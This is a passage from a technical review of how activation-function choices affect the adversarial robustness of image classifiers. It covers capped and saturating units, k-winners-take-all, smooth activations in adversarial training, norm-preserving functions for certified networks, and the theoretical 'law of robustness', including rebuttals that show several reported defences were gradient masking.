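The limit does not depend on the size of the perturbation either. It allows the same change in output for an imperceptible perturbation as for replacing an image of a cat with one of a truck, so it does not guarantee that a small perturbation is harmless. Zantedeschi and colleagues also define F to include the final conversion to probabilities. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so with t = 1, the value they used in their main defence, an uncapped network satisfies the same inequality.

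A cap also has no effect on units that operate below it. If no unit's summed input exceeds t for any picture within the perturbation budget, capped and uncapped networks with the same weights have the same outputs, gradients and adversarial examples. In the earlier example of a unit that sums 3,072 pixel values, an aligned perturbation of 8/255 raised the sum by 0.96. If the sum starts at 0.3, it rises to 1.26. A cap at t = 2 changes nothing, and with t = 1 the output still rises from 0.3 to 1. The cap helps more when a unit's sum is already well above it. If an attacker lowers a sum from 1.5 to 1.1, the output of a ReLU falls by 0.4, but the output of a unit capped at 1 stays at 1.

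The results are mixed. The table compares the two functions in networks attacked with the fast gradient sign method at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The last two rows use networks trained on noisy copies of the pictures and attacks computed on another network.

| Network and data | Attack | ReLU | Bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | White-box | 73.88% | 87.74% |
| Residual, MNIST | White-box | 61.88% | 58.51% |
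| Convolutional with noise training, MNIST | Transfer | 98.47% | 98.08% |
| Convolutional with noise training, CIFAR-10 | Transfer | 59.96% | 55.65% |

The cap improved the plain convolutional network by almost 14 points but slightly weakened the residual one. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network with ordinary ReLU did better under all five transfer attacks. The white-box figures come from a single-step attack, and a multi-step attack would probably lower them.

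Zantedeschi and colleagues also measured the average size of the loss gradient at the MNIST test images. With noise training it was 0.0244 for ReLU and 0.0753 for bounded ReLU, compared with 0.0609 for the undefended network. Local sensitivity was therefore about three times higher with the cap, whereas one would expect it to be lower if bounding the output also reduced the slope.

### Driving units into saturation

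A cap has little effect if units rarely reach it. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) instead trained networks so that most units operated on the flat parts of the activation function. They took the idea from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Voltages can add up along a dendrite, but ion channels in its membrane make it respond more like a set of switches. According to Nayebi and Ganguli, a neuron can therefore add up only tens to hundreds of inputs linearly. Many parts of the dendrite are far below or far above their switching point, where a small change has almost no effect. If adversarial examples arise from adding up thousands of tiny changes, such a neuron should resist them.

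Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites. They added a penalty to the training loss,

λ Σₗ Σᵢ φc(hᵢˡ),

where hᵢˡ is the summed input to unit i in layer l, and φc measures the distance from there to the nearest flat part of the activation function. ReLU is flat for all negative inputs, so its penalty is max(0, h), which pushes units towards switching off. The sigmoid is never completely flat, so they used its slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), as the penalty. They started with λ = 0 and raised it gradually during training.

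They tested the method on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 0.25. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.41% | 5.62% |
| On adversarial examples | 81.71% | 91.04% | 83.83% |
| With the saturation penalty | 94.43% | 94.59% | 98.45% |

Clean accuracy with the penalty was between 95.24% and 99.33%, a loss of at most about three points. Nayebi and Ganguli also ran longer attacks that followed the gradient towards a chosen wrong label without limiting the size of the perturbation. In some cases, such as an attempt to turn a 3 into a 7, the saturated network's classification did not change even after 30 million steps.

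The saturated sigmoid network classified 97% of ordinary test digits correctly, so there were certainly images that it would classify as a 7. An attack that may change every pixel by any amount should be able to reach one of them. The failure should have been a warning that the gradient was probably not guiding the attack.

Nayebi and Ganguli measured how the output changed as they blended one digit into another. In the saturated network, it stayed almost constant for most of the blend, then switched abruptly. They interpreted the flat stretches as a source of robustness. However, the gradient in a flat stretch gives an attack no information about where the switch is, and the switch may be very close to the original image.

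### The rebuttal

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, attributed the robustness to numerical failure. They trained their own three-layer networks with the saturation penalty and got a similar result, and the sigmoid version was 96.6% accurate under the ordinary attack. More than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an unsaturated network. For 97.9% of the pictures every element was zero, so the attack left the picture unchanged. The single sigmoid unit in the earlier example failed in the same way.

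To obtain usable gradients, Brendel and Bethge multiplied the input to each sigmoid by a factor below 1, but only while calculating the gradient. A modest reduction keeps a saturated unit's output close to 0 or 1 but makes its slope large enough to compute. The images produced with these gradients reduced the original network's accuracy from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU version, the final conversion to probabilities had saturated, so they scaled down the last layer's activations instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. Both attacks took a single step.

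Without the original code, Brendel and Bethge could not rule out that their reproduction differed from the original networks, and they did not test the convolutional network, which had the highest score. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey that describes the method, mentions the rebuttal but no reply to it. The defence failed so completely in the reproduction that it seems reasonable to treat the original result as gradient masking unless somebody shows otherwise.

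Another of Nayebi and Ganguli's explanations was that saturated networks had a few very large weights and many near zero. For a linear classifier, this can help because an attacker's small changes add up to less when a few inputs have most of the weight. However, the networks in Brendel and Bethge's rebuttal had a similar distribution of weights and were still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

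Saturation caused the same problem in a later defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a group of classifiers that each produced one binary digit of a code word for the class. The defence applied a sigmoid to each classifier's output and then took logarithms, which made the gradients unstable. The published accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every picture grey. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and logarithms, changed the attack's loss function and repeated the attack from several starting points, which reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 5%.

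### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, interfered with gradients on purpose. Their activation function, k-WTA, looks at the outputs y of a whole layer, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise.

The function resembles the competition between units in sparse coding, but it leaves the k largest activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero in a single step. In most of the experiments, k was 10% or 20% of the layer's size.

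The k-WTA function can change its output much more abruptly than ReLU. Suppose that two units have outputs of 0.50 and 0.49, and that k = 1. The layer passes on (0.50, 0). If a perturbation raises the second output by 0.02, the layer passes on (0, 0.51), and the next layer receives its input through a different set of weights. With ReLU, the same perturbation would change only the second output, by 0.02. Like ReLU, k-WTA has no upper bound.

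Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps are densely packed. In a wider layer with random weights, a smaller change in the input's direction is almost certain to alter the set of winners. An attacker's gradient is valid only up to the next jump. They argued that training still works because different training pictures activate largely different sets of units in a wide layer, so adjusting the weights for one picture rarely disturbs the others. They wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated", which describes gradient masking fairly exactly. They still thought their method would withstand BPDA, because the errors of any smooth approximation would build up from layer to layer.

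Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the slope over a wider area by averaging, at each step, the gradients of 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture. This attack worked with 100 steps, or two million gradient calculations per picture. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, with k at 10% of each layer.

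| Training and activation function | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy in the original tests | Under the averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Ordinary, k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Adversarial, k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where k-WTA removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. If the activation function prevents the training attack from finding effective perturbations, the network has little to learn from.

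Xiao and colleagues also reported good results under transfer attacks, with 62.6% accuracy for the ordinarily trained k-WTA network and 18.9% for ReLU. But they computed the perturbations on a VGG19 network, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer attacks work well only if the source closely resembles the target. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) selected k-WTA for further testing because, if the reported results held up, it would have been the first case of gradient masking that helped against both white-box and black-box attacks.

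### Steeper functions

If milder activation functions were safer in general, steeper ones should be more fragile. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, reported the opposite. Their network compares a handwritten digit with 2,000 learned patterns, called memories, and passes each match through a rectified polynomial:

Fₙ(z) = zⁿ if z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

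The score for each of the ten digits is the tanh of a difference between sums of these values. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) explains that an equivalent feedforward network has hidden units whose activation function is the derivative of Fₙ. This derivative is proportional to z when n = 2, which gives an ordinary ReLU, and to z²⁹ when n = 30.

Suppose a picture matches one memory with strength 1.1 and another with strength 0.9. A ReLU (n = 2) responds 1.2 times as strongly to the better match, while z²⁹ (n = 30) responds about 337 times as strongly. The network therefore combines many partial features when n is small and relies almost entirely on the best match when n is large. As a result, the memories learned at n = 2 or 3 are fragments useful for several digits, while most of those learned at n = 20 or 30 look like a typical example of one digit.

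Krotov and Hopfield altered test digits along the gradient until the network was exactly undecided between two classes. At n = 2 or 3, the result looked like the original digit with some speckled noise. At n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or a digit with a faint second one on top. They also made adversarial examples just past this decision boundary and tested them on the other networks. The n = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the examples made with n = 2 or 3. Its error rate on clean digits was 1.80%, compared with 1.51% for n = 2.

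Adversarial examples made on the n = 30 network itself did fool it, as the procedure guarantees. The transfer result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the examples were only one step past another network's boundary, and such examples often fail to transfer. The blended digits are better evidence, because the changes were visible and meaningful, and the gradient attack reached the boundary, so the gradients had not simply vanished as in the saturated networks. A less direct attack might still find a smaller perturbation, since a very steep function can lead a gradient attack along a poor route. The experiments also used only MNIST, where the best match among 2,000 memories can identify a digit, and this is much less likely to work for photographs.

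*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* groups this network with Nayebi and Ganguli's, because both depart from the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. The linear account therefore doesn't favour mild functions as such. A steep function can also stop thousands of small changes from adding up, by letting a few strong matches outweigh all the weak ones. But neither steepness nor mildness reliably predicts robustness. k-WTA is infinitely steep at its jumps and offered no protection, and *Memory as an Energy Landscape* warns that robustness in dense associative memories does not carry over to arbitrary networks with high-degree activation functions. Robustness seems to depend more on what the units learn to respond to than on the shape of the function alone.

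### Tanh in the final feature layer

Xu, Li and Yang (2020), in *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer*, changed the activation function in one layer only. A classifier's last hidden layer produces a list of features, f, and the network scores each class i by multiplying f by a weight vector wᵢ. Xu and colleagues argued that an attacker has to rotate f from one class's sector into another's, so the weight vectors should point as far apart as possible. They added a penalty that pushes every weight vector towards the same length s and every pair towards

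wᵢ·wⱼ = s²/(1 − K),

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the angle between any two vectors is then about 96°.

They replaced ReLU with tanh in the feature layer for two reasons. ReLU features are never negative, so a class whose weights were all negative could never receive a positive score. ReLU also lets the network reduce its classification loss by lengthening the feature vector f, which does not make f harder to rotate. With P tanh features, the length of f is at most √P, so the network has to improve the angles instead.

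Without adversarial training, a Wide ResNet with this design had 94.10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.40% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. If 78.40% were its real robust accuracy, this 2020 network would beat the current RobustBench leader by almost five percentage points.

The design could plausibly mask gradients. Xu and colleagues set s to 0.1, and this Wide ResNet has 640 features, so no logit can exceed 0.1 × √640, or about 2.5, if the penalty holds exactly and the constants are zero. No class can then get a probability above about 65%. The classification loss therefore stays well above zero, and making the feature vector f longer keeps reducing it during training. Tanh units can lengthen f only by moving closer to −1 or 1, where the computed slope can round to zero, as it did for the sigmoid unit. This is a hypothesis about the trained network, but an attacker could easily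 test it by skipping the tanh and attacking the summed inputs, as Carlini and Wagner did with defensive distillation.

One of the attacks Xu and colleagues used was originally adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues had designed it to break MMC, a defence that classifies a picture by finding the nearest of several fixed points in feature space. The attack moves the features directly towards each wrong class's point, and reduced MMC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5%. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a small network, the same type of attack left MMC with 25.96% accuracy, so their version may have been weaker. It left the tanh network at 64.88%, although 100 steps of ordinary PGD reduced that network to 56.22%. The attack was not adapted to the tanh network, which learns its own weight vectors and has a saturating layer in front of them.

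They also compared tanh with ReLU and two of its variants, keeping the weight penalty in place. Clean accuracy was almost the same for all four, and tanh did best under PGD. Tanh could have produced this result by making the network more robust or by making the gradients less useful to the attack.

### Recent tests with AutoAttack

Without adversarial training, a new activation function only has to beat a low baseline to show some benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial robustness to below 10% accuracy. Recent work has mostly combined new activation functions with adversarial training instead.

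*RCR-AF* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks are more accurate under AutoAttack with its new activation function than with ReLU or the smooth alternatives GELU and Swish. The function combines GELU's smoothness and retention of negative inputs with ReLU's steady rise, and it also restricts the network's complexity. Because it changes several properties at once, it is hard to attribute the gain to any one meaning of "less extremizing". *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also uses AutoAttack, but it studies smoothness, specifically how abruptly the activation function's slope changes.

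*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents A3, which strengthens some activations and weakens others. It raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 4.99%, counting an image as correct only if the network classified the clean version and all four attacked versions correctly. Clean accuracy fell modestly. The evaluation also included AutoAttack. A3 is an unusual component added to a conventional network, so, like MeanSparse, it also needs testing with an attack designed to account for how it rescales activations.

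## Smooth and norm-preserving activation functions

Smooth activation functions replace the sharp corner of ReLU with a curve. Unlike capped or saturating functions, they keep growing as the input grows, so they limit large activations hardly more than ReLU does. Researchers adopted them because they seemed to make adversarial training work better. Norm-preserving functions such as MaxMin are used instead in networks that are proven to withstand perturbations up to a certain size.

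### Why the corner of ReLU can matter

Adversarial training uses gradients both to build attacks and to update the weights. These gradients pass through the activation functions, and the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as a unit's summed input crosses zero.

Suppose that the summed input to a ReLU unit is −0.01. The unit contributes nothing to the gradient, although a tiny change to the picture could switch it on and let its outgoing weights affect the output. A one-step attack cannot take this into account. The unit's incoming weights also receive no gradient from that picture, even if the unit would have been useful.

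Three common smooth alternatives are

softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ),

SiLU(z) = z·σ(z),

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z),

where σ is the sigmoid and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU also goes by the name Swish. A sharper softplus, ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, comes closer to ReLU as α increases. The table shows the slopes near zero.

| Function | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 0.1 |
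|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| Softplus | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Softplus with α = 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| SiLU | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GELU | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

For larger inputs, the slopes of SiLU and GELU rise to about 1.10 and 1.13 before falling back towards 1. These functions are therefore not "less extremizing" in the sense of responding less to large inputs.

### Smooth adversarial training on ImageNet

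The strongest result for smooth functions comes from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255, each generated by a single gradient step from a random start. They then tested it against 200-step PGD with the same perturbation limit. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3%, and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%.

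To find out where smoothness helps, they kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs but used the slope of softplus with α = 10 when computing gradients. They could do this for the training attack, the weight updates, or both.

| Gradients that use the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Training attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
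| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Harder training examples added 1.5 percentage points and better weight updates added 2.8. Together they added 3.9 points, less than half of SiLU's 9.3-point gain. Using the sharper softplus for the outputs as well brought robust accuracy to 38.7%. The remaining 3.6 points came from replacing this softplus with SiLU. Both functions are smooth, so smoothness alone cannot explain those points.

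Extra computation during training helped far less than an activation function with a smooth slope. Adding a second step to the training attack raised the ReLU network's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and doubling the length of training lowered it by 1.8 points.

Comparing ELU with CELU provides cleaner evidence that the corner itself does harm. For negative inputs, ELU outputs α(eᶻ − 1) and CELU outputs α(e^(z/α) − 1), and both leave positive inputs unchanged. They are identical at α = 1. At α = 2, both have a lower limit of −2, but the slope of ELU jumps from 2 to 1 at zero while CELU stays smooth. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points with ELU and only 0.5 with CELU.

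Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains, because a smooth function should make the attacker's gradients more useful. The SiLU network's accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 42.3% when the attack was extended from 50 to 200 steps, and the attack defeated the network completely at a budget of 16/255. Xie and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on ImageNet, so the absolute accuracies may be somewhat high.

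### Smaller gains on CIFAR-10

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found much smaller differences. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps and a budget of 8/255, and kept the version most robust on a separate validation set. They repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra images from a large web collection. The table gives robust accuracy under a mixture of strong attacks, including two from AutoAttack.

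| Activation function | CIFAR-10 only | With extra pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| SiLU | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| GELU | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| Softplus | 50.61% | 57.83% |
| ELU | 49.20% | 56.48% |

Gowal and colleagues report gains of 0.8 and 1.13 points for SiLU, although the accuracies they list differ by only 0.60 points in the first case. The ReLU results varied by about a quarter of a point between training runs, so SiLU's advantage is probably real but small. The other smooth functions showed no consistent benefit, and Gowal and colleagues concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice".

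The training attack could explain part of the gap between the two papers. A ten-step attack recalculates the gradient after each step, so it can respond to units that have just switched on. A one-step attack cannot, so it should benefit more from a smooth slope. In tests of ReLU networks by Gowal and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from 33.48% after training with one step to 47.75% with two and 50.80% with ten. However, more attack steps do not change ReLU's effect on the weight updates, and that effect made the larger contribution on ImageNet.

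The dataset, or the training settings that go with it, must matter too. Xie and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. GELU improved on ReLU by 0.7 points and softplus by 2.3, but SiLU and ELU were significantly worse than ReLU, so a weak training attack is not enough to make SiLU helpful.

The SiLU network's error rate was 4.1 points higher even on its CIFAR-10 training pictures, whereas on ImageNet, using the smooth slope for weight updates had reduced the training loss. Xie and colleagues suspect that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is unusually sensitive to its settings. That seems reasonable, but it does not explain why SiLU in particular does worse. Repeating the ImageNet comparison with ten attack steps would help.

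### Curvature and overfitting

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argued that the important property of an activation function is its curvature, defined as its largest second derivative. This is 0.5 for SiLU, about 0.8 for GELU and 2 for LiSHT (z·tanh(z)). ReLU's curvature is effectively infinite because it has no second derivative at its corner.

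They studied robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall if adversarial training continues for long enough. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps in training and a 20-step PGD test at 8/255. The last column is for the version that did best on a validation set.

| Activation function | Attacked training pictures, final | Attacked test pictures, final | Attacked test pictures, best version |
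|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is 33.21 points with ReLU and 7.24 with SiLU. Almost all of this difference comes from SiLU's lower training accuracy, and the final test accuracies are nearly the same. With well-timed early stopping, ReLU does better than SiLU.

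The advantage of SiLU was larger on CIFAR-100, where its final robust accuracy was 24.29% against 18.81% for ReLU. With early stopping, the two were again almost equal, at 25.82% and 25.91%. Low curvature therefore seems to have much the same effect as early stopping. Gowal and colleagues used early stopping, which may be one reason they found so little difference between activation functions.

This effect does not require smoothness. Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs still has a corner, though a less sharp one than ReLU's, and its gap was only 4.03 points.

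Singla and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which they do not present as a proof. In a two-layer network, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the picture are proportional to those of the activation function. Smaller second derivatives mean that an attacker needs a larger perturbation if everything else stays equal, but training with a different activation function also changes the weights and gradients.

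### Learnable and tuned shapes

If the best shape depends on the data, a network could learn the shape during adversarial training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with a function they call PSSiLU:

PSSiLU(z) = z·(σ(αz) − β)/(1 − β).

The parameter α controls how sharply the function bends near zero, and β controls its response to negative inputs. All units share the same two values, so the function adds only two parameters to the whole network. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a Wide ResNet-28-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

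| Activation function | CIFAR-10 only | With six million synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| SiLU | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| SiLU with a learned α | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | 48.26% | 61.96% |

With the synthetic images, a ResNet-18 with PSSiLU reached 58.21%, close to the result for the Wide ResNet with ReLU, which has 25.3 million more parameters. Without them, PSSiLU did no better than ReLU on the ResNet-18 and two points worse than ordinary SiLU.

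It is not clear why the second parameter helps. Dai and colleagues penalised large values of β, and training drove β to zero, which turns PSSiLU into SiLU with a learned α. The two functions in the last rows of the table therefore ended up with the same form, yet their robust accuracies differ by 1.59 points with synthetic pictures. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra parameter helps training find better weights. Some of the difference may also be variation between runs.

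Training generally increased α, which brings the function closer to ReLU. If low curvature were always better, one would expect α to decrease. A plausible explanation is that overfitting is less of a problem with millions of extra images, so the network benefits more from a function that lets it fit the data closely.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* also found that an intermediate curvature, between about 4 and 10, works best. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 51.37% with ReLU, 51.69% with GELU and 48.08% with SiLU. The best function, at 54.79%, was z·σ(αz) with α = 14. Its slope rises from about 0 to about 1 as the input goes from −0.1 to 0.1, so it is essentially ReLU with a slightly rounded corner.

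A network with ordinary SiLU can compute the same functions as one with the tuned version, although the paper attributes its lower accuracy partly to limited expressiveness. The tuned function equals SiLU(14z)/14, so ordinary SiLU gives the same result if the weights and biases leading into each unit are 14 times as large and the weights leading out are one-fourteenth as large. The difference in accuracy must therefore arise during training, for instance because of the starting weights or the penalty on large weights.

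Each network in this comparison was trained only once, so the 0.32-point gap between GELU and ReLU is weak evidence of a real difference. The gain from tuning is more credible because two related functions with the same curvature also scored about 54.5%.

Controlled comparisons give conflicting results on whether SiLU is better than ReLU on CIFAR-10. SiLU did better in both settings that Gowal and colleagues tried, but worse in the 2026 comparison and in the early-stopping results of Singla and colleagues. When Dai and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, SiLU did better than ReLU without synthetic images but worse with them. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven functions in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and found ReLU best for both clean and robust accuracy.

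Leading models often use smooth functions. Gowal and colleagues chose SiLU for the Wide ResNet that set a CIFAR-10 record of 65.88% in 2020, and Swin transformers, which lead the ImageNet ranking, use GELU by default. These successes are weak evidence for the functions themselves. The 2020 model beat the previous record by 6.35 points, but it also used a larger network, a different training loss and averaged weights.

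### From a score margin to a certified radius

None of the functions so far comes with a guarantee. One way to get a guarantee is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, L. If the highest score is s₁ and the next highest is s₂, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to

r = (s₁ − s₂)/(√2·L)

can change the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* calls this length a certificate. The factor √2 appears because a perturbation can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. If the list of scores moves by a total distance d, the gap between two of them can close by at most √2·d.

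Suppose a network with L = 1 scores "cat" at 2.1, "dog" at 1.4 and every other class lower. The certified radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.495, and calculating it takes only one forward pass. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures whose answer is both correct and certified at a given radius.

An ordinary network also has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound, which is usually far too high. If each of ten layers can double a change, the bound is 1,024, and the certified radius in the example shrinks to less than 0.0005. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so that L is at most 1.

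### Why ReLU wastes part of the margin

ReLU satisfies this limit because it never increases distances, but it often reduces them. For large margins, a network's scores should change as fast as the limit allows when the image moves from one class towards another. ReLU blocks this change in every inactive unit, and later layers cannot compensate because the limit prevents them from amplifying anything.

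The absolute value |x| is a simple example, since its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. A network can compute it by applying ReLU to x and −x and adding the results. But the weights (1, −1) that produce x and −x can stretch distances by √2, as can the weights (1, 1) that add the results. If no layer may stretch distances by more than a factor of 1, both sets of weights must be divided by √2. The network then outputs |x|/2, which halves the margin and the certified radius.

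MaxMin avoids this loss by taking units in pairs and outputting the larger value followed by the smaller one. In the example, the two units contain x/√2 and −x/√2, and MaxMin turns them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|.

Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse introduced the general version, GroupSort, in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018). GroupSort divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Sorting only rearranges the values, so gradients pass back through it with their length unchanged. According to *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019), Anil and Lucas proved that networks with pairwise sorting can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 while keeping their own constant no higher than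 1.

Sorting involves competition between units, as k-winners-take-all does, but its output has no jumps. In the earlier example, a perturbation raises the second of two outputs from 0.49 to 0.51, and MaxMin's output changes only from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.51, 0.50).

ReLU's disadvantage applies to plain stacks of layers. A residual layer can compute x − 2v·max(v·x, 0), where v is a vector of length 1. This leaves x unchanged if v·x is negative and otherwise reflects x, so the layer preserves length even though it contains a ReLU. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that a class of residual networks based on ReLU can also approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

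### Current certified accuracies

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far for this type of network on most of the standard tests. Its linear layers only rotate or reflect the features, which preserves distances. Its activation function takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. This function is closely related to MaxMin, which is equivalent to rotating the features, taking the absolute value of half of them and rotating back.

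| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic pictures | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with synthetic pictures | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On the full ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

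These radii are ℓ2 lengths, so the figures are not comparable with RobustBench scores at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 36/255, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than 1/255.

The choice between norm-preserving functions matters little. When Hu and colleagues replaced their activation function with MaxMin in a CIFAR-10 network trained without synthetic images, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 fell only from 73.2% to 72.7%.

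## What theory says about adding parameters

Designers of certified networks restrict every layer to keep the Lipschitz constant low. The "law of robustness" from the LessWrong exchange describes how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data while keeping that constant low. It is the best theoretical support for the view that today's networks are too small.

### One hidden unit per training point

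Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, proposed the original version for networks with one hidden layer of k units. Suppose the training set consists of n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and a coin toss gives each point the label +1 or −1. Such labels have no pattern, so a network can only memorise them. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that any network that does so almost certainly has a Lipschitz constant of at least

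c√(n/k),

where c is a fixed positive number.

Memorising the labels takes only about n/d units, but under the conjecture a network of that size has a Lipschitz constant of √d or more. With n units, the constant need not grow with d. Each training point xᵢ, with label yᵢ, can have its own unit, which contributes 10·yᵢ·max(xᵢ·x − 0.9, 0) to the output. This contribution is yᵢ at xᵢ and zero at any point more than 26° away. Random points in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so each unit responds to only one training point, and the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of about 10. According to the conjecture, no method can keep the constant from growing with d using far fewer than n units.

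Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as n close to d. Six years later, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved it for all continuous piecewise-linear activation functions, including ReLU, apart from one logarithmic factor. The main obstacle was that the weights may be arbitrarily large. Shmalo overcame this by analysing the creases in the network's output, where a hidden unit switches on. Creases in different places cannot cancel each other, so a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change slope by more than 2L at any of them. The argument does not carry over directly to smooth functions such as SiLU.

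### The general theorem

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the law to almost any family of functions with p adjustable parameters, including deep networks. In a two-layer network each hidden unit has about d weights, so p is about kd and √(n/k) becomes √(nd/p). The theorem concerns any function f in the family whose training error satisfies

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε.

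With high probability over the choice of training data, every such function has

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The noise level σ² is the part of the squared error that even the best possible predictor cannot avoid on new data, because the input does not fully determine the label. A model with a training error below σ² has memorised some of the accidents in its training labels, and ε measures by how much.

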